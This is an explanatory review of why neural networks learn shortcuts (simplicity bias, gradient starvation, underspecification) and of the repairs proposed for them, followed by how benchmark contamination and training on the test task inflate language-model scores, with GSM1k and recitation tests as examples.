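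In another experiment, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green. The tint was unrelated to the animal, yet accuracy fell by about 20 points or more when all the test photographs were green. They traced the fall to a hidden correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels, which a tester would have missed by checking only whether tint predicted the label.

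### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a different reason networks prefer one feature to another, *simplicity bias*, which is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly treated this bias as a virtue because it helps explain why networks with millions of weights don't just memorise their data.

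To test it, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the two answers using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one answer and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the two answers in five bands needs four.

In one of their datasets, each image has a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph underneath. A zero always goes with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks got perfect scores. When the researchers randomised the digits in the test images, the networks' outputs no longer had any relation to the right answer. When they randomised the vehicles instead, the outputs hardly changed, so the networks had ignored the vehicles. Lack of capacity doesn't explain this, because one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars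 from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

In another dataset, the simple feature could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each of the complicated features was always right. Small networks still used only the simple feature, and they scored about 94% or 95% on new examples. Without that feature, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%. So a preference for simple rules can lower accuracy even on in-distribution tests.

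These results support the claim that training tends to find a shortcut even when the intended solution fits the data just as well. But they come from artificial datasets in which one cue is far easier to learn than the other. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. It gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

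### Gradient starvation

The two-weight model also shows *gradient starvation*, a mechanism named in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Both of the model's gradients include the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when the margin $m$ is 0 and about 0.007 when it is 5. Once the shortcut has given an example a large margin, that example has almost no further effect on either weight, including the core one.

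Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a precise definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength that occur together in the examples. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, whose output is almost a linear function of its weights.

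Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane, in two groups that curve around each other. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (constraints that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely) did not restore the curved boundary.

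Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This discourages the network from becoming so confident about an example that the example stops contributing to training. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85% of the training photographs show blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. With spectral decoupling, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2% and the average fell to 91.6%. The method did not need labels for which photographs showed men, but the researchers had to tune four extra settings.

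### Underspecification

Simplicity bias or gradient starvation should lead repeated training runs to the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much runs differ by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

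They did something similar with BERT, training it from scratch five times and adapting each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested the models on sentences that gave enough information to settle the answer, and measured the correlation between each model's choices and the actual share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

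Two versions of an epidemic model can fit the same data equally well and still predict different outcomes. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.4 with 5 days, so both fit the first weeks of data equally well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 15%.

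Networks can share a bias even when their training is underspecified. All 50 ResNets lost about 56 points on the pixelated photographs, and the seed made little difference. The seed mattered more for the gender shortcut in BERT. Shah and colleagues also found evidence of a shared bias, since small input changes that caused errors in one of their networks tended to cause errors in the others.

The explanations also differ on what makes a network favour one feature over another. In the two-weight model both features are equally simple, so simplicity bias can't explain the result, but a difference in strength can. Geometric skew can occur even when the shortcut isn't simpler, and it can persist however long training continues. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation applies. Averaging several independently trained networks might help if they had learned different shortcuts, but when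 Shah and colleagues tried it on their datasets, the combined network still ignored all the complicated features.

### Repairs that use knowledge of the shortcut

The most direct repair is to rebalance the data so that the shortcut feature no longer predicts the answer. In the two-weight model, giving the exceptions as much total weight in the loss as the other examples reduces the initial gradient on the shortcut's weight to zero. Rebalancing requires a group label for each training example, such as "waterbird on land".

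Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made a version of Waterbirds in which the background was unrelated to the bird. A ResNet-50 trained on it scored 91.9% on its worst group, compared with 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures. That version required new pictures, whereas cutting the original dataset down to equal groups would leave 56 pictures in each, or 224 out of 4,795. Giving the exceptions more weight keeps all the data, but Nagarajan and colleagues' argument implies that the geometric skew remains, because the network still has only 56 waterbirds on land to fit. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a finding by Idrissi and others that both cutting and reweighting can compete with more elaborate methods with careful tuning.

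Balanced groups don't guarantee equal results either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because that group is harder for it to learn.

Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. Their method, *group DRO*, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

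$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. This also needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

The method achieved little when used naively. A large network can bring the loss close to zero on every training example, so no group does badly enough to need attention. The method worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by ending training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of new examples.

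| Dataset | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

For MultiNLI, the inference benchmark, they grouped sentence pairs by answer and by whether the pair contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. The repair lowered BERT's average score only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.4%, so its main drawback was that the groups had to be labelled.

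Early stopping hurt ordinary training badly on the two image datasets. If a network can't fit every example, the easiest way to lower the average loss is to fit the common groups and leave errors in the rare ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut also learns the core feature. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94.0% on pictures with a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds well, but the background usually had more influence on its answer.

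Their repair keeps the whole network except its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They retrain that layer on a small set of examples in which every group is the same size. The retraining takes very little computation because it is logistic regression on features the network already has. They report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods on the standard tests.

The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there, so experiments on networks without this pretraining are more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues paired digits with other pictures, as Shah and colleagues had done. When the easy digit always matched the answer in training, the networks scored 0% on the groups where it didn't. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature with high accuracy if that feature was another digit or an item of clothing. This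 worked less well with cars and trucks, unless the easy digit failed to match the answer in at least 1% of the training images. Extreme simplicity bias therefore seems to depend on having no such exceptions and a very large gap in difficulty between the two features. In milder cases, the network still learned the core feature.

### Training on several environments

The repairs above only work for shortcuts that someone has already identified. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method, IRM, that tries to avoid this limitation by using data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The idea is that a shortcut will usually be more reliable in some environments than in others, while the core feature works equally well in all of them.

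The method splits the network into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that uses them. It looks for features that allow the same classifier to be the best one in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the condition is

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that solving the invariant risk minimization problem exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers use an approximation. The original guarantee that the solution will work in new environments covers linear models and requires sufficiently varied training environments.

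The usual demonstration is Colored MNIST, where a classifier must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test. A classifier that uses colour should give it more weight in the first environment than in the second, so no such classifier is the best in both.

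Pezeshki and colleagues report that ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and IRM scored 67.1%. Spectral decoupling scored 68.4% without using the division into environments, and a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. But the researchers tuned all the methods on the test environment, which they say isn't a valid assumption in general.

In Colored MNIST, colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments, more often than shape can be, so a developer who chose between models using only data from those environments would prefer one that relied on colour. Because the shortcut is the most accurate rule for the training distribution, the low score of ordinary training is little evidence of simplicity bias or starvation.

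*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports very different results for the same reversal of colour: 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 21.2% for group DRO. Another eleven existing methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's own new method scored 59.9%. The most likely reason IRM did so much worse than in the other study is that the final models were chosen differently.

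Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both worked on IRM, had already argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. They built DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, each divided into several domains, and used it to compare nine algorithms under three ways of choosing a model. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the best published results across the datasets.

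Later papers kept using the testbed. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) describes a common procedure in which researchers leave out one domain, train on the others, and choose the model with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. The paper reports that its own method achieved better results than ordinary training. But this procedure selects models for their in-distribution accuracy, which a shortcut can raise.

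Nagarajan and colleagues say the DomainBed result doesn't vindicate ordinary training, and suggest that nobody may yet have found a substantial improvement on it. The result also doesn't contradict the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers knew the shortcut, labelled the groups accordingly and tested on those same groups. Even methods that need no group labels for training usually depend on this knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that researchers tune them on validation sets with many exceptions to the shortcut.

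### A gradient-based repair for language models

Language models have too many possible shortcuts for anyone to label them all. Some researchers have tried changing what the model predicts, for instance by having it predict several tokens at once. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) presents SART, a method that keeps next-token prediction but changes how much each training example counts.

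SART compares the gradient of each training example with the average gradient on a separate validation set in which every answer follows the intended rule. If they point in different directions, learning from the example probably won't help with the intended rule. It also measures how much of the example's gradient comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. With $A$ for the cosine similarity between the two gradients and $R$ for the answer's share, the version they tested gives each example a shortcut score of

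$$S = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\; R - 0.5)$$

and a weight of $e^{-3S}$. An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ has a score of 0.6, so it counts for about 17% of its normal weight. SART then removes part of the gradient of suspicious examples before updating the model.

On test examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, SART averaged 87.9% over three tasks. Ordinary training scored 19.4%, group DRO 36.0% and the best of the other methods 54.6%.

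This is weak evidence that the method would help a chatbot. The model had 3.2 million weights, about a hundredth as many as D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models. The tasks were synthetic, with 2,000 training examples each. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers added up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. Cao and colleagues mention commonsense and planning benchmarks in their introduction but don't include any in their experiments.

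SART also had 500 validation examples without the shortcut, a quarter the size of its training set. The obvious alternatives are to train on those examples directly or to retrain the last layer on them. Neither is among the eleven methods compared, so the study can't show that the gradient scores are a better use of the clean examples.

When an example's gradient has a similarity below 0.3 to the validation gradient, SART removes the component that lies along the validation gradient. This removes a harmful component when the similarity is negative, but when it is between 0 and 0.3, SART removes the part of the update that would have helped. The paper's main comparison reports 87.9% on the examples where the shortcut fails, but its table of alternative settings reports 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

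## 2019 to 2024: what reused and leaked test sets do to a score

A held-out score tells us about performance on new data only if the held-out examples had no influence on the model. But researchers reuse the same test set for years. They try a setting, keep it if the score rises and publish the result, and the next team starts from there. Choosing models this way leaks some information about the test answers into the models, even if nobody trains on those answers. The models could then improve on the test examples without improving on others, which is known as *adaptive overfitting*.

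### New photographs for old benchmarks

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers on newly collected pictures for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower than on the original test set. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), rebuilt the test sets of both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another image benchmark, by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, the researchers took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object.

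Every model did worse on the new pictures. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts. With $L_S$ for the error on the old test set, $L_D$ for the error on the process that produced it, and primes for the new versions,

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{change of distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

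The new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures, so sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. Comparing many models helps separate the other two parts, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test, so adaptive overfitting should have given them larger drops. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an early convolutional network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while that of the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

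A small, uniform increase in difficulty would produce this pattern. In a simplified version of a model from Recht and colleagues, a classifier with skill $s$ has an accuracy of $\Phi(s-d)$ on a test of difficulty $d$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 98.4% corresponds to $s-d = 2.14$, and 88.5% to 1.20. Raising the difficulty by 0.45 lowers these accuracies to 95.5% and 77.3%, almost exactly what the researchers measured.

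They also showed how easily the choice of pictures can change a test's difficulty. From the same pool of Flickr photographs, they built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets that differed in how often the workers had selected each picture as an example of its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with a 73% selection rate, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%.

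This doesn't fully explain the main result. The original pictures had a selection rate of 71%, so the new set with the 11.8-point drop was slightly easier by that measure. Something else must have made it harder for the networks. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for the models as on the old ones, so the difficulty seems to be specific to the networks.

Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that adaptive overfitting had inflated every model's score on the original test set by about the same number of points. But after years of reuse, the test sets still showed which models were better. This was reassuring for benchmarks with a fixed training set that excludes the test examples, conditions that language model training often doesn't meet.

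### How test questions get into the training text

Language models learn from text collected from the web, where researchers also publish benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmarks can contaminate training data. A web crawl can pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Datasets for teaching models to follow instructions can contain similar questions with answers. Some developers also deliberately add test questions to the training data to raise their models' scores.

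New benchmarks are hard to keep out of training data because people quickly copy them into repositories, forums and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. Researchers can also leak their own questions by testing a model with them. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) notes that thousands of researchers had sent their hardest test cases to GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, and that OpenAI began excluding such data from training by default only in spring 2023.

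Suppose a model can answer 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them. If 20% of the questions have leaked and the model always gets those right, its score is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.76.$$

If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $l$ of the test questions has leaked, the leak adds $l(1-a)$ to its score. A 20% leak would add 12 points for a model with a true accuracy of 40%, but only one point for a model at 95%. Leaks therefore make weak models look closer to strong ones, and a strong model's score can be close to its true accuracy even if many of the questions have leaked.

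An ordinary test can normally expose a model that has only memorised its training examples, because the test questions are new to it. If those questions have leaked into the training data, the model can recite memorised answers without the test exposing it.

### Looking for a leak

Developers can search their training text for long strings of words that also appear in a benchmark, and delete the matches. This misses paraphrases and translations. Newer checks are broader. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. It covered the new training tasks, but not the much larger body of text that a language model first learns from. Outsiders usually can't check that text because most companies don't publish it.

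Researchers can test a model for leaked benchmark questions by measuring its loss on them. Models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on, so an unusually low loss is a warning sign. But a question can also be predictable because it is written in a conventional way.

Another method is to give the model the first half of a test question and check whether it produces the second half. But a model may be able to infer the second half from the first. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. One sentence is "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases", and the other replaces "easier" with "harder". A model given one sentence could produce the other without having been trained on it.

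The order of the questions provides better evidence of leakage. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet turned into chatbots. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then wrote out the next four problems in the benchmark's order. It included their reference solutions and reproduced the misspelling "examble". A model couldn't work out the next problem from the one before, so ERNIE had almost certainly been trained on a copy of the file.

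If a model doesn't recite any test questions, that is only weak evidence that it never trained on them. It may have learned from shuffled or reworded copies, or it may have learned the answers without being able to reproduce the questions. Qin and colleagues say that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data was clean.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data was collected. *The Illusion of Mastery* (ICLR Blogposts) uses results from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on the later problems. This suggests contamination, but the later problems might also have been harder. The comparison is more reliable when the new questions are as difficult as the old ones.

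### GSM8K and its replica

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year ($3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 52 = 624$). By June 2024, the top models reportedly scored over 95%.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to write an original one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers selected 1,205 whose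 answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and kept the set private.

To check whether GSM1k matched GSM8K, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k. People picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested two models trained only on data from before 2021, which predates GSM8K's release, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This last check is weak, at least for the GPT-2 model, which solved less than 1% of either set.

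The table shows accuracy for some of the models. Zhang and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | −0.6 |
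| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models showed almost no drop. The figures for individual models are less certain than the pattern, because they depend on the prompt. With a different prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. A DeepSeek mathematics model went from 3.1 points better on GSM1k to 6.4 points worse, while its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%.

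Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, so it wasn't just reciting answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did so well either because their developers were more careful about contamination or because the models are good enough at arithmetic that having seen the test makes little difference. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to protect only its largest model from contamination. The formula for leaks supports this, since a 20% leak adds only 1.4 points for a model that can solve 93% of the problems. GPT-4o's steady score is therefore good evidence that it could solve problems of this kind, but it isn't evidence that GSM8K was missing from its training data.

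To find out how much of the drop came from memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). They call 0.36 a squared correlation in the abstract, but report it as the correlation in the analysis.

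Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the relationship was modest and had exceptions. Two versions of the same Mistral model gave it the highest and lowest probabilities but had similar drops. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd gave it a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it with rewards for correct reasoning steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that scored best.

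GSM1k can reveal memorised answers, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works for every problem written in the style of GSM8K, because it copies that style. Altered problems are better for detecting such shortcuts. GSM-Symbolic, a later test, uses GSM8K problems with changed names, numbers and conditions.

### Practising for the test

Even if no test questions leak, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on the same kind of task. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) compares this to a school preparing its pupils specifically for an exam, which people would normally say makes the exam less meaningful. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call the practice *training on the test task*. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training text and choosing the mixture of training text by its effect on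 benchmark scores. They don't consider it malpractice.

They compared 56 base models on GSM8K and MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Newer models often have more computation behind them, so the researchers separated the effect of a model's age from the effect of its training computation $C$ by fitting its accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\; \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, $c_e$ is the point at which more computation starts to help, and $\alpha$ measures how much it helps. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

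The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the original gap by training only some copies of the older models on the practice material.

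Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gap on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which doesn't require a model to choose from lettered options. They did better than the older models when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, so they seem to have become better at answering in that format.

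Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that some model families looked clearly better than others before the extra training but not after it, and that the rankings on both benchmarks changed significantly. Their results also weaken claims of *emergence*, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models are large enough. With enough extra training, smaller models also scored above chance, and their scores could be used to predict those of larger models.

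The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result. Practice on multiple-choice questions probably teaches a model little of the knowledge that MMLU covers, so much of the improvement is likely to come from familiarity with the format. But 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics. If the newer models had learned it that way, their advantage on GSM8K was real, though a buyer could infer little from it about how well they do anything else.

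Equal practice requires computation, and many tasks have no suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids separate training data by using reinforcement learning at test time. After this step, the rankings of models on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, agreed much more closely.

### Measurements from 2026

Qin and colleagues applied their recitation test to four base models and 20 benchmarks. They counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it in full, along with any options and the right answer. The table shows the share of leaked questions for some of the benchmarks.

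| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

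The WinoGrande figures are similar for all four models, as expected if the models were working out one sentence from its twin. The differences elsewhere are very large. The paper's title says that leaking is accelerating, but the table can't show this for base models because it has no earlier versions to compare them with. The paper's evidence of change over time comes from coding agents.

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's benchmark scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

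This penalty is too harsh to give a good estimate of ability. If 20% of the questions had leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 56%, because it would get no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions were eligible for credit. It got about 86% of the eligible questions right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones.

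The 6-point gap may understate the effect of the leak. A model that recited four-fifths of the test had probably been trained on the rest too, so the 86% may also be inflated. Measuring what ERNIE can do would require problems it could not have seen, such as a new replica of the kind Zhang and colleagues commissioned.

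## 2022 and 2023: networks that learned the statistics of logic problems instead of logic

Leaked questions and careless annotation are faults in how people build a dataset. If a program generates logic problems from scratch, nobody's writing habits can give the answers away, and the problems aren't on the web for a model to memorise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained networks on such problems and found that they learned shortcuts anyway. (This is a different team from the one behind GSM1k.)

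### SimpleLogic

The set of problems is called SimpleLogic. Each problem describes a person called Alice, using adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't matter. It lists some *facts* ("Alice is frail") and some *rules* ("If frail, then helpless"), and ends with a *query*, such as whether Alice is disgusted. A rule has one to three conditions, which must all hold, and one conclusion. The right answer is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False otherwise. A problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules.

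A procedure called *forward chaining* solves all of these problems. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until no new facts appear. One of the paper's examples has 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. The query is whether she is disgusted.

1. Two rules start from "frail", so Alice is helpless and broad-minded.
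2. "If helpless, then impatient" applies, so she is impatient.
3. "If impatient, then long" applies, so she is long.
4. No other rule adds anything. Alice would be disgusted if she were blushing, or frantic, or frail, long and fancy, but nothing makes her blushing, frantic or fancy. The answer is False.

The *depth* of a problem is the number of steps in its shortest proof. If Alice is lonely, and the rules lead from lonely to tame, from tame to friendly and from friendly to dull, then proving that she is dull takes three steps, so the problem has a depth of 3. For a query that is False, the depth is how far the search goes before it fails. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0, where the query is already one of the facts, to 6.

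### Weights that solve every problem

Zhang and colleagues worked out a set of weights that makes BERT carry out forward chaining, so if it fails at this, the reason isn't that it has too few layers. BERT is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. In each of its layers, an operation called *attention* copies information from some positions in the text to others.

In their construction, the first layer stores every rule as three conditions and a conclusion, with a code for each adjective and a number for whether it holds so far. Rules with fewer conditions get fillers that are always true. In each later layer, attention matches the conditions against all the conclusions with the same code. A condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1 if some matching conclusion holds, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The layer adds the three values to get a sum $s$, and sets the rule's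 own conclusion to

$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3)-\max(0,\,s-2.4)\big].$$

If all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any of them fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore does one round of forward chaining. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for 10 steps, and with these weights it solved every problem in SimpleLogic.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

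### Two ways to generate the same problems

Choosing uniformly from all possible problems would make a poor training set, because more than 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In *Rule-Priority*, a program chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, picks them at random, and works out the answer by forward chaining. In *Label-Priority*, it first labels each adjective true or false at random, then generates facts and rules that agree with those labels.

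Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and forward chaining solves them all. The methods differ only in how often they produce each kind of problem. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 at each depth, and trained BERT on most of them. The table shows BERT's accuracy on new problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
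| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem produced a network that scored well on both. But when the researchers slightly altered the Label-Priority program so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, the network's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

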